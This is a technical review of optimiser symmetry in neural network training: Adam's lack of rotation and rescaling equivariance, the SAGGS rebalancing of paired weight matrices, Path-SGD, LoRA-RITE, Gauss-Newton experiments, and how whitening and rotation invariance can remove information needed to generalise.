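The second test gave each row of U and V its own scale, which respects the rotations but still scales the rows unequally. The error was 0.461, closing about 30% of the gap between Adam and the version with one shared scale. Singh attributes that 30% to broken symmetry and the rest to unequal scaling. The split is rough, because sharing a scale within each row also removes some of the unequal scaling. Individual scales do speed up training, since the version with one shared scale needed about eight times as many steps as Adam to fit the data.

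Other tests show that respecting rotations is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding the hidden matrix. Signum does not respect rotations, but it recovers the matrix almost perfectly if its learning rate falls slowly enough over a long run. Shampoo does respect them, but with fixed damping it did worse than Adam at four of five larger problem sizes. Singh also built a preconditioner that respects rotations, but its error is 0.61, worse than any method in the table. How fast a method grows small singular values relative to large ones also matters.

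Lowering the learning rate doesn't bring ordinary Adam to the same solution as gradient descent. Singh tested this by filling in missing entries of four hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light at each pixel, and compared the methods at equal training loss. As the learning rate fell, Adam with one shared scale kept approaching gradient descent's solution. Ordinary Adam stopped getting closer while its distance from that solution was still hundreds to thousands of times the distance between two gradient descent runs with different learning rates.

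### Rotated twins in attention heads

The query and key matrices of an attention head have the same symmetry as U and V. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two copies in a pair differed only by such rotations and saw the same data in the same order.

Rounding errors accumulate, so even an equivariant method can't keep two copies identical. Singh therefore also trained "noise twins", unrotated pairs whose initial weights differed by about 10⁻⁷. The table gives the relative difference between the outputs of each pair.

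| Optimiser and difference at the start | After 1 step | After 1500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, rotated | 0.0036 | 0.77 |
| Adam, noise only | 0.0000003 | 0.000016 |
| SGD, rotated | 0.0000003 | 0.00002 |
| Muon, rotated | 0.0000002 | 0.85 |
| Muon, noise only | 0.0000003 | 0.87 |

Under Adam, the rotated copies separated at the first step, and their query-key products ended 56% apart. Muon's rotated copies ended about as far apart, but its noise twins drifted equally far, so the cause is numerical instability rather than a failure to respect rotations.

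The rotation changed which network Adam found but did not noticeably change its accuracy. The final accuracies of the two Adam copies differed by at most 0.23 percentage points.

Rotating the coordinates can matter if someone wants to merge the networks by averaging their weights. For models trained on text, averaging the weights of rotated twins trained with Adam gave a loss 0.052 nats per prediction higher than the mean of the twins' losses, even after Singh rotated one twin to match the other as closely as possible. Merging did not raise the loss with rotation-equivariant optimisers, or with Adam if the twins shared a short initial period of training or were both fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 small.

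Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) has this symmetry as well. It fine-tunes a large model by freezing each original weight matrix and training a small correction BA, the product of a tall matrix and a wide one. Replacing B by BQ and A by QᵀA leaves the correction unchanged. In Singh's tests, Adam again separated rotated copies at the first update, while SGD, Muon and Adam with one shared scale kept them within about 10⁻¹⁵ of each other. On text, the corrections that Adam learned ended 0.28 apart, but the held-out losses differed by less than 0.001 nats. These adapters are also easy to merge by averaging the products BA, which don't depend on Q.

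## Experiments that rescale paired weight matrices

Rotating a transformer's queries and keys together changes its weights without changing its outputs. A simpler change with the same property is to multiply one weight matrix by a positive number c and divide its partner by c. The rotation doesn't affect how gradient descent or Muon trains the model, but the rescaling does. Experiments show that a large imbalance between paired matrices can ruin a training run, but the much smaller imbalances found in ordinary models probably do little harm.

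### Which matrices form pairs

Kim lists four pairs in common transformers for which the trade is exact.

| Pair | Why the outputs stay the same |
|---|---|
| Query and key | Attention scores are products of queries and keys, so c and 1/c cancel |
| Value and output | The output matrix multiplies a weighted sum of the values |
| Up and down matrices around a ReLU | ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for positive c |
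| Up and down matrices in SwiGLU | The output is linear in the up matrix if the gate stays fixed |

SwiGLU layers are a common replacement for ReLU layers. A SwiGLU layer multiplies the up matrix's output by a gate computed with a third matrix, the gate matrix, and then applies the down matrix. The gate matrix must keep its scale because the gate is nonlinear.

With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, doubling the incoming weight and halving the outgoing one changes the output. GELU(1) is 0.841 and GELU(2) is 1.954, so if the input and both weights start at 1, the output changes from 0.841 to 0.977. In a GELU network, only the two attention pairs can be rescaled without changing the output.

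Normalisation layers don't remove these symmetries, because they act on the vectors passed between sublayers, not on the paired matrices. Biases must be rescaled along with the query, key, value and up matrices. If several query heads share one key head, they must all use the same c.

Rescaling is only one of the reparameterisations that leave attention unchanged. Zhao and colleagues point out that one can apply any invertible matrix to the queries and its inverse transpose to the keys.

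### What AdamW would have to change

In AdamW, adjusting the learning rate η, the constant ε and the weight decay λ can compensate for a uniform rescaling. Kim proves that when the scales differ between parameters, adjusting these values separately for each coordinate is necessary and sufficient.

Consider a parameter that is s times as large in a second run. Its gradient is s times smaller, so suppose that its averages have been transformed to match, to m̂/s and v̂/s². Write u for √v̂, and let bars mark the second run's settings. After the step, the second run's parameter must still be s times the first run's:

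(1 − η̄λ̄)sθ − η̄m̂/(u + sε̄) = s(1 − ηλ)θ − sηm̂/(u + ε)

This has to hold for every θ, m̂ and u.

1. Set m̂ = 0. The remaining terms agree for every θ only if η̄λ̄ = ηλ.
2. With those terms gone, the rest simplifies to η̄(u + ε) = sη(u + sε̄). Matching the coefficients of u gives η̄ = sη, and matching the constants gives ε̄ = ε/s.
3. Combining the two results gives λ̄ = λ/s.

After a query–key rescaling, the query matrix would therefore need c times the original learning rate and the key matrix 1/c times, so no shared rate can work for both. The theorem assumes no gradient clipping (shrinking the whole gradient whenever it is too long). Clipping would add a further dependence on scale.

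Kim's smallest example is a network with two weights, a and b, whose output is ab and whose loss is (ab)²/2. One run starts at (1, 1) and the other at (c, 1/c), so both outputs are 1. All the derivatives are positive, so Adam's first step subtracts η from every weight. The new outputs are

(1 − η)² = 1 − 2η + η²

(c − η)(1/c − η) = 1 − η(c + 1/c) + η²

and they differ by η(c + 1/c − 2). With η = 0.1 and c = 100, the first output is 0.81 and the second is −8.99. The second run's loss has jumped from 0.5 to about 40, because a step of 0.1 is tiny for a weight of 100 and huge for a weight of 0.01. The imbalance is not always harmful, though. With c = 10, the second run happens to land exactly on the minimum.

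### Rules that use one matrix's gradients

Could a different optimiser avoid the problem while still using the same learning rate in both runs? Kim considers rules that update a matrix W by

ΔW = −ηΨ(x) − ηλW

where x is the history of that matrix's own gradients and Ψ is any function of it. Multiplying W by c divides x by c, and an equivariant rule must return an update c times as large. The decay term already does so, which leaves the condition

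Ψ(x/c) = cΨ(x)

Standard rules don't satisfy it. Suppose that multiplying all gradients by s multiplies Ψ by sᵏ. Setting c = 2 gives 2Ψ(x) = 2⁻ᵏΨ(x), so Ψ is zero unless k = −1. Gradient descent and momentum have k = 1, while Adam with ε = 0, Lion, and Shampoo without its stabilising constant have k = 0.

Adam with a positive ε has no single k, but it is also ruled out because its steps stay bounded as the gradients shrink to zero. If Ψ never exceeds some bound near zero, then Ψ(x) = Ψ(x/c)/c is at most that bound divided by c for every large c, so Ψ(x) must be zero.

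The theorem leaves room for two kinds of rule that use only gradients:

- **Rules with k = −1.** An example is to divide the gradient by its squared length. Another is Adam without its square root, if ε is zero. Both share the problem of huge steps near a minimum.
- **Rules that couple the two matrices.** If the pair has gradients P and Q, one can update the first matrix along |Q|²P and the second along |P|²Q. Rescaling the pair multiplies the first direction by c² · (1/c) = c, as required. But these steps shrink with the cube of the gradients, so this rule would be very slow near a minimum.

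A rule can also use information other than gradients. The two invariant optimisers described below use the weights, and K-FAC uses the activations.

### Training after an imposed imbalance

Kim tested how much the scale of the pairs matters by training language models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Before training, Kim multiplied one matrix of each chosen pair in layer ℓ by exp(0.2ℓ) and divided the other by the same factor, counting layers from 0. This made deeper layers more unbalanced without changing the network's function.

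Some runs also used Kim's remedy, SAGGS (Symmetry-Aware Gradient Geometry Stabilization). Every 100 steps, it rescales the two matrices in each pair to have equal Frobenius norms. If the first norm is ρ times the second, SAGGS divides the first matrix by √ρ and multiplies the second by √ρ. This doesn't change the network's function either. Soft SAGGS makes only part of the correction each time, by default changing the ratio from ρ to √ρ.

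The table gives the final perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The first three rows are averages over seven random seeds, and the last row is an average over three. The models use different tokenisers, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Model, optimiser and edited pairs | Largest c | No edit | No edit, rebalanced | Edit | Edit, rebalanced |
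|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101M parameters, AdamW, query–key | 100 | 22.88 | 22.91 | 23.28 | 22.90 |
| 31M, AdamW, all pairs | 9 | 20.83 | 20.81 | 21.58 | 20.80 |
| 101M, Lion, all pairs | 100 | 24.15 | 24.20 | 58.32 | 23.86 |
| 297M, AdamW, all pairs | 490 | 25.51 | 25.42 | 111.45 | 25.64 |

Rebalancing lowered the edited models' perplexity by 0.374 ± 0.026 in the first row and 0.780 ± 0.040 in the second, where ± is the standard deviation across seeds. With Lion, rebalancing lowered perplexity for every seed, but the reduction varied much more (34.5 ± 25.2). In a single run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the edit raised perplexity from 23.81 to 221.24, and rebalancing lowered it to 23.70.

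These runs also used gradient clipping, so the mismatch in step sizes may not explain all of this damage. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the edit raised the average gradient norm before clipping from 0.68 to 27.8. The enlarged gradients of a few matrices can trigger clipping that shrinks the gradients of all the others.

One comparison, in a model with 22 million parameters, gave the opposite result. The edit slightly improved perplexity, from 34.39 to 34.20, and a variant of SAGGS with an added penalty on imbalance gave 34.30.

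### Does ordinary training need rebalancing?

Without an imposed imbalance, rebalancing made almost no difference. The gain was −0.025 ± 0.034 in the first row of the table, 0.019 ± 0.024 in the second and −0.055 ± 0.232 with Lion. By the end of the unedited AdamW runs with 101 million parameters, the query and key norms differed by a factor of about 1.2, so there was little to correct.

Larger imbalances arise naturally. Kim examined Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints (copies of the weights saved throughout training). In the 410-million-parameter model, the query and key norms started nearly equal and drifted apart by a factor of up to about 6 in deep layers, but in the 1-billion-parameter model they stayed within about 4% of each other.

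Kim did not measure whether the drift affected the loss, but another of the experiments suggests that a factor of 6 is harmless. An edit makes the norms of a balanced pair differ by a factor of c², so a factor of 6 corresponds to c ≈ 2.5. Kim varied the strength of the query–key edit in the 101M model, using one seed for each strength. When the largest c was 10, which makes the norms differ by up to a factor of 100, the gap between edited runs with and without rebalancing was only 0.01. The gap was 0.35 when the largest c was 100 and 3.00 when it was 1000. The comparison is rough, since Pythia is a different model and its imbalance built up gradually.

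Rebalancing can also hurt performance. Full SAGGS with Lion raised the mean perplexity over three seeds from about 23.9 to 30.1, with a standard deviation of 10.6. Rebalancing changes the scale of new gradients but leaves Lion's average of past gradients at the old scale, so many of the signs in its updates can flip at once. Rescaling the average too brought the perplexity down to 24.1, and Soft SAGGS gave 24.0 without rescaling it.

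### Editing a checkpoint

Engineers often resume training from a checkpoint with a fresh optimiser, for example when they import a model without the optimiser's stored averages. Kim trained a model with 123.8 million parameters for 10,000 steps, reset the optimiser and continued training from four copies for 5,000 steps each. Kim applied the edit to all pairs in three of the copies. The edit, including any initial rebalancing, changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001.

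| Copy | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| No edit | 20.84 |
| Edit | 24.62 |
| Edit with SAGGS | 20.85 |
| Edit with Soft SAGGS | 20.85 |

An engineer who checked only the loss of the edited checkpoint would not notice anything wrong with it.

Keeping AdamW's averages and transforming them along with the weights does not solve the problem. In a test on the 31M model, rescaling the weights raised perplexity by 0.054 when Kim transformed the averages and by 0.056 when they stayed at the old scale. This fits the theorem, which requires changing the learning rates as well as the averages.

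An engineer can still restart training exactly, however, by balancing the weights of both checkpoints and either transforming the averages to match or resetting them. The two runs then begin from identical numbers and remain identical. Kim confirmed this by fine-tuning GPT-2 with 774 million parameters after dividing the query matrices by 8 and multiplying the key matrices by 8. Without balancing, the edited run's most likely next token differed from the balanced run's at 7.3% of positions after 200 steps. With balancing, all predictions matched. Such differences don't necessarily make the predictions worse. In a similar test on a smaller GPT-2, the edited run ended with a loss about 0.011 nats lower than the unedited one.

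### Path-SGD, an invariant optimiser from 2015

Instead of repeatedly correcting the weights, one can build an optimiser that gives equivalent updates at every scale. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, did this for ReLU networks. A path is a chain of connections from an input to an output. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the product of the weights along every path unchanged. Path-SGD therefore measures an update by how much it changes these products. Considering each weight w separately gives the rule

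Δw = −(η/γ) ∂L/∂w

where γ is a sum over all paths through w. For each path, one multiplies together the squares of all the other weights on it.

Suppose w leads into the rescaled neuron. Rescaling divides w's gradient by c. It also divides the neuron's outgoing weights by c, and every path through w continues along one of them, so γ is divided by c². The update is therefore multiplied by c²/c = c, just like w itself.

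In Kim's example, γ is b² for the weight a and a² for the weight b. The gradients are ab² and a²b, so the updates are −ηa and −ηb. Both weights shrink by the same proportion, so the output becomes (1 − η)² = 0.81 whether the run starts at (1, 1) or (100, 0.01).

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but a forward and backward pass through the network with squared weights computes all the sums together. This takes about as long as processing one extra training example per batch.

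Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 4000 neurons on four sets of small images. For the unbalanced starts, they picked a hidden neuron at random 2000 times and rescaled it each time by a random factor, typically around 10. Stochastic gradient descent and AdaGrad did much worse from these starts, and in many cases their errors were too large to fit on the plots. Path-SGD's curves were the same from balanced and unbalanced starts. From balanced starts, it often reached a given loss sooner than the other two methods, and its final test error was sometimes considerably lower, although stochastic gradient descent was slightly better on CIFAR-100.

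*Path-SGD* does not cover attention layers. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) applies the idea behind *Path-SGD* to rebalancing, using path products to choose a new scale for each neuron in a ReLU network. Rescaling once before training significantly improved results for some combinations of dataset and architecture and worsened them for none of those tested. This suggests that equal norms are not the only sensible target for rebalancing.

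### LoRA-RITE

In low-rank adaptation, replacing B by BR and A by R⁻¹A leaves the correction BA unchanged for any invertible matrix R. Balancing the norms of B and A can't remove all of this freedom. It is also impossible at the usual initialisation, where one factor is zero, because rescaling a zero matrix leaves it zero.

Yen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Done RITE*, built an optimiser, LoRA-RITE, whose updates to BA are the same for every R. Let G be the gradient with respect to the product BA, so that the gradient for B is GAᵀ. Without running averages, the update of B works as follows:

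1. Factor Aᵀ as UH, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors and H is a small square matrix. H contains the scale of A, and U contains only the directions that A covers.
2. Remove the scale from the gradient by computing N = GAᵀH⁻¹ = GU.
3. Update B by ΔB = −η N(NᵀN)^(−1/2)(Hᵀ)⁻¹.

Since A = HᵀUᵀ, the resulting change in the correction is

ΔB A = −η N(NᵀN)^(−1/2)Uᵀ

H no longer appears, and the only remaining freedom is to rotate U to UQ. This turns N into NQ, and the two rotations cancel. The rule for A has the same form. Kim's theorem does not apply because the update of each factor depends on the other factor's weights.

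Muon's direction for N is N(NᵀN)^(−1/2). The whole rule for B is input-whitened Muon with AAᵀ in place of the average products of the layer's inputs. The full optimiser also keeps running averages and converts them to the new directions whenever U changes.

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that Yen and colleagues define invariance only for the product BA. Equivariance, as used so far, also requires the separate factors to correspond after each step. The simplified rule above also meets this stricter condition if A and B have full rank.

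Yen and colleagues fine-tuned two of Google's Gemma language models, searching for the best learning rate for each optimiser and dataset. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks and the larger model's accuracy on one of them, the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems.

| Optimiser | Gemma 2B, average | Gemma 7B, average | Gemma 7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 54.33% | 68.71% | 48.37% |
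| Shampoo | 53.77% | 68.12% | 49.05% |
| Lamb | 57.18% | 74.69% | 50.64% |
| LoRA-RITE | 58.81% | 76.91% | 55.50% |

Lamb is a version of Adam that makes each matrix's update proportional to the matrix's norm. It is therefore invariant to rescaling by a single number, but not to every R. Switching from Adam to Lamb gave 64% of LoRA-RITE's average gain over Adam on the smaller model and 73% on the larger one, but only about a third of the gain on GSM8K. If invariance explains these gains, invariance to rescaling by a single number accounts for most of the average gain.

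But the optimisers also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of invariance. Yen and colleagues mention an earlier method, Riemannian gradient descent, that is invariant under every R but did worse than Adam in its developers' experiments. They attribute this to its lack of momentum and adaptive step sizes.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. Because one factor starts at zero and the other at random values, standard optimisers often change one a lot and the other hardly at all. Under mild assumptions, an invariant optimiser that uses the same rule for both factors keeps each factor's contribution to the layer's output at a steady size as the network gets wider.

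### Choosing between the remedies

Rebalancing works with any optimiser and needs only two norms per pair about every hundred steps. But it corrects only the scale of each pair, and the optimiser still depends on scale between corrections. An invariant optimiser is unaffected by scale at every step and can cover a larger group of changes, but each kind of structure needs a new update rule. LoRA-RITE took 5 to 8% longer per step than Adam and applies only when the loss depends on the two factors through their product.

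Several later optimisers for low-rank adaptation also take the invariant approach. Ding (2026), in *Rotated Manifold Optimization for Low-Rank Adaptation*, optimises the product directly rather than each factor separately. *LoRA-TSD* (2026) computes a Muon-style update for the product and then divides it between the factors. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) combines the two remedies. Its update is the same for every factorisation, and its algorithm also rebalances the factors' scales.

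## Does coordinate independence improve training?

An invariant optimiser avoids the damage that badly scaled weights can cause, but ordinary networks rarely have that problem. If such an optimiser trains ordinary networks better than Adam does, invariance may not be the reason. The optimiser may be better conditioned, meaning that it makes progress at similar rates in steep and flat directions of the loss, or the experimenters may have tuned it more carefully.

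Good conditioning doesn't require invariance. Take the loss (θ₁² + 0.01θ₂²)/2. With a learning rate of 1, a gradient descent step removes the whole error in θ₁ but only 1% of the error in θ₂. If we store θ̄₂ = θ₂/10 instead of θ₂, the loss becomes (θ₁² + θ̄₂²)/2, and one step reaches the minimum. Gradient descent is now as fast as Newton's method, although it still depends on the choice of coordinates.

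### Gauss-Newton on small networks

Best McKay and colleagues compared Adam, Muon and Newton's method with two versions of Gauss-Newton. One uses the second derivatives of the loss as its output metric, and the other uses the identity matrix.

The regression test fitted a network of 12,951 parameters to a sum of sine waves, using ten random seeds. It used two losses: the fourth power of the error, and log-cosh, which is nearly quadratic for small errors and nearly linear for large ones. A second test classified MNIST digits with cross-entropy loss.

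| Optimiser | Squared error, quartic loss | Squared error, log-cosh loss | MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton, second derivatives | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 84.9% |
| Gauss-Newton, identity | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 98.1% |
| Newton | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 92.4% |
| Muon | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 97.4% |
| Adam | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 97.7% |

With the log-cosh loss, both versions of Gauss-Newton ended with errors about 20,000 times smaller than Adam's, and they took 7,001 steps while Adam took 200,001. With the quartic loss, only one version did well, and the other did worse than Muon. On MNIST the order reversed, and the version with second derivatives, which is natural gradient descent when the loss is cross-entropy, came last.

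The output metric can explain these differences, but invariance can't, because it is the same in both versions. With the quartic loss, the identity metric makes small errors shrink very slowly. On MNIST, the second derivatives approach zero as the classifier becomes confident, so inverting them becomes numerically unstable. Natural gradient descent reached about 90% accuracy in roughly ten steps and then got worse. Heavier damping might have prevented this.

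Tuning could account for part of the regression results. Gauss-Newton and Newton's method used a line search over 31 step sizes at every step, while Adam and Muon each used a single learning-rate schedule that peaked at 0.001 and decayed to zero. I would be surprised if a better learning rate closed a gap of 20,000, but it could change the order of the methods that finished close together. The line search can't explain why Gauss-Newton beat Newton's method, because both methods used the same one.

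The implementations were also only approximately invariant, because the compressed matrices kept only the larger eigenvalues, which depend on the coordinates.

### A differential equation that defeats Adam

The strongest result comes from scientific computing. A physics-informed network represents the solution of a differential equation, and its loss measures how badly its output violates the equation and the boundary conditions. Such networks are notoriously hard to train. Best McKay and colleagues used the Allen–Cahn equation, a standard benchmark that describes how a mixture separates into two phases:

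∂u/∂t + 5u³ − 5u − 0.0001 ∂²u/∂x² = 0

The network had 3,021 parameters. Over five seeds, Gauss-Newton reached an average relative error of 0.01% in 4,001 steps. Adam's error was 40% after at least 50,000 steps. Newton's method had an error of 99% after 8,001 steps, hardly better than predicting zero everywhere. Earlier work had needed specialised architectures and several other training techniques to get errors as low as Gauss-Newton's. Without Gauss-Newton, the same scheme for choosing training points had given errors about a hundred times larger.

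A gap this wide is good evidence for Gauss-Newton on this kind of problem. But we can't attribute the gap to invariance alone, because Gauss-Newton also removes the uneven scaling that makes these losses hard to minimise.

In the third case study, on dynamic programming, a network had to predict the shortest time in which an object can come to rest at a target when it can only be pushed at full force in either direction. The network's own predictions served as training targets, so errors could compound. Only Gauss-Newton reproduced the S-shaped boundary in the exact solution. Newton's method found a coarse outline of the solution, while Adam and Muon missed its basic structure.

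A related experiment tested SOAP, which runs Adam in coordinates aligned with the eigenvectors of Shampoo's matrices. The task was to swing up a pendulum using a fixed set of random data. SOAP succeeded with 50,000 data points, while AdamW's median success rate passed 50% only with 500,000. This time the experimenters tried four learning rates for each method.

All of these networks were small. No run took more than an hour, and Best McKay and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't scale to the largest networks.

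### Fewer steps in language-model pretraining

In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) tested how much full Gauss-Newton would help language models of up to 150 million parameters if compute were not a constraint. Their method never stores the Gauss-Newton matrix. At each step, they replace the network by its linear approximation and the loss by its quadratic approximation, minimise the result with many steps of Muon, and then choose a step length by line search.

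They counted the steps each method needed to reach a loss of 3.25, using batches so large that a bigger batch would hardly have helped.

| Method | Tokens per batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton | 240 million | 54 |
| Gauss-Newton, one layer at a time | 120 million | 78 |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 |
| Muon | 40 million | About 860 |

These reductions are impressive, but "step" means something different in each row. With 240 million tokens per batch and about 131,000 per inner batch, one Gauss-Newton step contains about 1,800 steps of Muon on the approximate problem. The implementation was about 1.5 times slower than standard training. Abreu and colleagues present the method as a way to measure what better second-order methods could achieve, not as a practical optimiser.

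The advantage also disappears at smaller batch sizes. When every method trained on 3 billion tokens, Gauss-Newton and SOAP performed similarly with batches of up to 4 million tokens. With 120 million tokens per batch, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW's loss was above 4.4. AdamW reached 3.4 on the same amount of data by taking more steps with batches of 1.2 million tokens. So Gauss-Newton makes much better use of very large batches, but these experiments don't show that it needs less data than a well-run small-batch method.

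The layer-by-layer version ignores interactions between layers, so it gives up invariance under coordinate changes that mix them. It still needed far fewer steps than SOAP, and with a fixed amount of data it nearly matched the full method for batches of up to 40 million tokens. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on the full equivariance group. Even the full method was not exactly invariant, because it solved the inner problem only approximately, using Muon, which depends on the coordinates.

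For larger models, the evidence concerns methods that respect only rotations of each layer's inputs and outputs. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained multi-billion-parameter models on trillions of tokens and found that SOAP and Muon, two such methods, consistently beat AdamW. They matched the typical update size across optimisers so that learning rates would carry over fairly, which makes poor tuning of AdamW a less likely explanation.

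The extra computation can offset some of the gain. In *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), a 760-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.847 with AdamW, 2.806 with Muon and 2.791 with SOAP. Each step took 15% longer with Muon than with AdamW, and 2.3 times as long with SOAP.

Gradient descent is also equivariant under these rotations. Muon and SOAP differ from it in conditioning, meaning how they scale the update along different directions.

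### A larger equivariance group and a higher loss

Input-whitened Muon, which is equivariant under every invertible linear change of a layer's inputs, is a more direct test. Sengupta and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter language model on 50 million tokens with several versions. Plain Muon reached a loss of 4.204, which varied by about 0.003 across three seeds.

| Version of whitening | Change in loss |
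|---|---|
| Full strength, damping 0.1 | +0.060 |
| Full strength, damping 0.3 | +0.043 |
| Half strength, damping 0.1 | +0.021 |
| Full strength before Muon's orthogonalisation, weak after it | −0.007 |

In the first three rows, the loss rises as the update gets closer to exact equivariance. Sengupta and colleagues attribute this to whitening, which puts more of the update into input directions that vary little in the data, so an update of a given size changes the layer's outputs less. Letting the whitened update keep its own size didn't help much, since the loss still rose by 0.052.

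Each version was run with one seed. All used the learning rate that worked best for plain Muon, so tuning might make up part of the difference. The model was also trained on less than one token per parameter, far fewer than in normal pretraining. Still, this is the closest thing to a controlled test of a larger equivariance group, and the result was negative.

The last row of the table improved the loss slightly, though it also changed the weight decay. Du and Su (2026), in *The Newton-Muon Optimizer*, obtained a clearer gain from a similar idea. If polar(X) again means X with every positive singular value replaced by 1, their update is

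W ← W − η polar(GK⁻¹)

where G is the gradient and K contains the average products of the layer's inputs. On a GPT-2 pretraining benchmark, it reached Muon's final loss in 6% fewer steps and about 4% less time.

This update uses the input statistics but is not equivariant under the larger group. If the inputs become Ba, the matrix GK⁻¹ becomes GK⁻¹B⁻¹, as a weight update should, but its polar factor transforms this way only when B is a rotation. In the earlier counterexample, with gradient (1, 1) and the first input doubled, the step converted back to the original coordinates is (0.89, 0.89) instead of (0.71, 0.71). So information about the inputs can speed up training even when the method is no more invariant than Muon, which suggests that conditioning is the cause. *Mousse* (2026) also corrects Muon's update with curvature estimates. It compared the methods over a range of learning rates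 and reports lower losses than Muon, SOAP and AdamW for models with 160 to 800 million parameters.

Other results from Sengupta and colleagues support the same conclusion. Late in training, they reduced the weight that Muon's update gives to the directions with the largest singular values. This change preserved Muon's rotational equivariance and lowered the loss by 0.012 in runs with 100 million tokens and three seeds. Muon had been stepping too far in those directions, where the loss curves most sharply.

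An even simpler change, applying Muon separately to the query, key and value matrices instead of to one combined matrix, lowered the loss by 0.025. This makes the equivariance group smaller, because the separate version is no longer equivariant under rotations that mix queries, keys and values.

That change also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. NorMuon, a variant that rescales each row of the update, beat Muon by 0.015 when the three matrices were combined, but by only 0.004 against Muon with separate matrices. Testing against only the weaker baseline would have overestimated NorMuon's benefit by a factor of nearly four.

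### What whitening removes from the data

Invariance can affect how well a network generalises, as well as how fast training lowers the loss. *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) proves that whitening can remove all the information a network needs to generalise.

The proof concerns networks whose first layer is fully connected and starts from random weights with no preferred direction. Suppose we rotate every input vector. If we rotate the first layer's initial weights to match, the new starting point is equally likely, and the original and new first-layer weights still differ only by that rotation after every step of stochastic gradient descent. The predictions therefore have the same distribution as before. Two datasets with the same inner products between data points differ only by a rotation, so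 the distribution of the predictions can depend on the inputs only through those inner products.

Now put n data points with d features each into the columns of a matrix X. Their inner products are the entries of XᵀX. Whitening multiplies the data by (XXᵀ)^(−1/2), so that all directions have equal variance, and the inner products become

Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X

with a pseudo-inverse if XXᵀ is singular. This matrix is the projection onto the row space of X. If there are at least as many features as data points, and the points are linearly independent, it is the identity. For example, the points (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) are almost the same, but whitening makes them perpendicular. Every data point is now equally far from every other, so nothing connects a test image of a cat to the cats in the training set.

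*Whitening and second order optimization both destroy information about the dataset* (2021), a summary of the work, states that this extreme result requires at least as many features as data points, and whitening that uses the training and test data together. If the whitening uses only the training data, the training points still become perpendicular, but a test point can remain closer to some of them than to others. With fewer features than data points, the projection is no longer the identity and some information survives.

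For a linear model with squared error, Newton's method on the original data is equivalent to gradient descent on whitened data, provided that the starting weights match and the Hessian is invertible. The Hessian is XXᵀ, which becomes the identity when the data are whitened, so the two methods are the same on whitened data. Newton's method is also affine equivariant, so it takes equivalent steps on the original and whitened data.

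More generally, an optimiser that is equivariant to every linear change of the inputs can't benefit from differences in variance between input directions, which whitening removes. Gradient descent can, because it fits high-variance directions sooner, which helps when they carry the signal and the low-variance ones are mostly noise. Losing these differences may be part of why whitening hurt Muon, though nobody has tested that explanation.

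Wadia and colleagues confirmed the loss of generalisation on several architectures, and it persisted when they relaxed the theorem's assumptions. But they also found that regularised second-order methods can train faster than gradient descent while losing less information than unregularised ones, and that generalisation sometimes improves. Like damping, this kind of regularisation brings back some dependence on the coordinates, so the best results may come from a method between gradient descent and full invariance.

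### A sparse target that rotation-invariant learners miss

Even a learner that is invariant only to rotations loses some information. In 2021, Manfred Warmuth, Wojciech Kotłowski and Ehsan Amid proved that every rotation-invariant learner needs many examples to learn a certain simple problem.

The inputs are the rows of a d × d Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are perpendicular. The labels are the entries of one column, so a linear model with a single nonzero weight solves the problem exactly. The learner sees the labels of k randomly chosen rows, and we measure its average squared error over all d rows.

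1. An unseen row is perpendicular to every row in the training set, and all rows have the same length. The inner products are therefore the same for every unseen row, and a rotation-invariant learner must give them all the same prediction. If the learner is random, the predictions have the same distribution, which can't lower the expected error.
2. The target column contains equally many 1s and −1s. The best single prediction for the unseen rows is their average label. This is usually close to 0, which gives a squared error close to 1.
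3. Even if the learner fits the k training rows perfectly, the expected error over all rows is at least 1 − k/(d − 1).

With 1,024 features, the error is still about 0.5 after 512 examples, and reducing it to 0.1 takes at least 921. The bound applies to any network with a fully connected first layer and rotation-invariant starting weights, if the optimiser is equivariant to rotations of the inputs. Gradient descent, Muon and Gauss-Newton meet this condition. Adam doesn't, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

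A much simpler network avoids the bound. It connects each input xᵢ to the output through its own chain of two weights, so its prediction is the sum of the terms uᵢvᵢxᵢ. Trained by gradient descent, it has an error of about (log d)/k, which is 0.1 after roughly 70 examples. It can represent the same linear functions as before, and only the parameters are different.

### Choosing coordinates for their bias

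A single weight shows why the product form favours sparse solutions. Store a positive weight w as u², and run gradient flow on u. The chain rule gives

dw/dt = 2u du/dt = −4u² ∂L/∂w = −4w ∂L/∂w

The speed is now proportional to w. If all weights start small, the most useful ones grow exponentially faster than the rest, and the data may be fitted before the others have grown noticeably.

For example, let the prediction be 2w₁ + w₂ and the target 2. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit this exactly. Gradient flow on w₁ and w₂ from zero ends at (0.8, 0.4), the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean length. If we instead run gradient flow on the square roots of the weights, starting both weights at 0.0001, it ends at about (0.995, 0.010), close to the sparse solution (1, 0).

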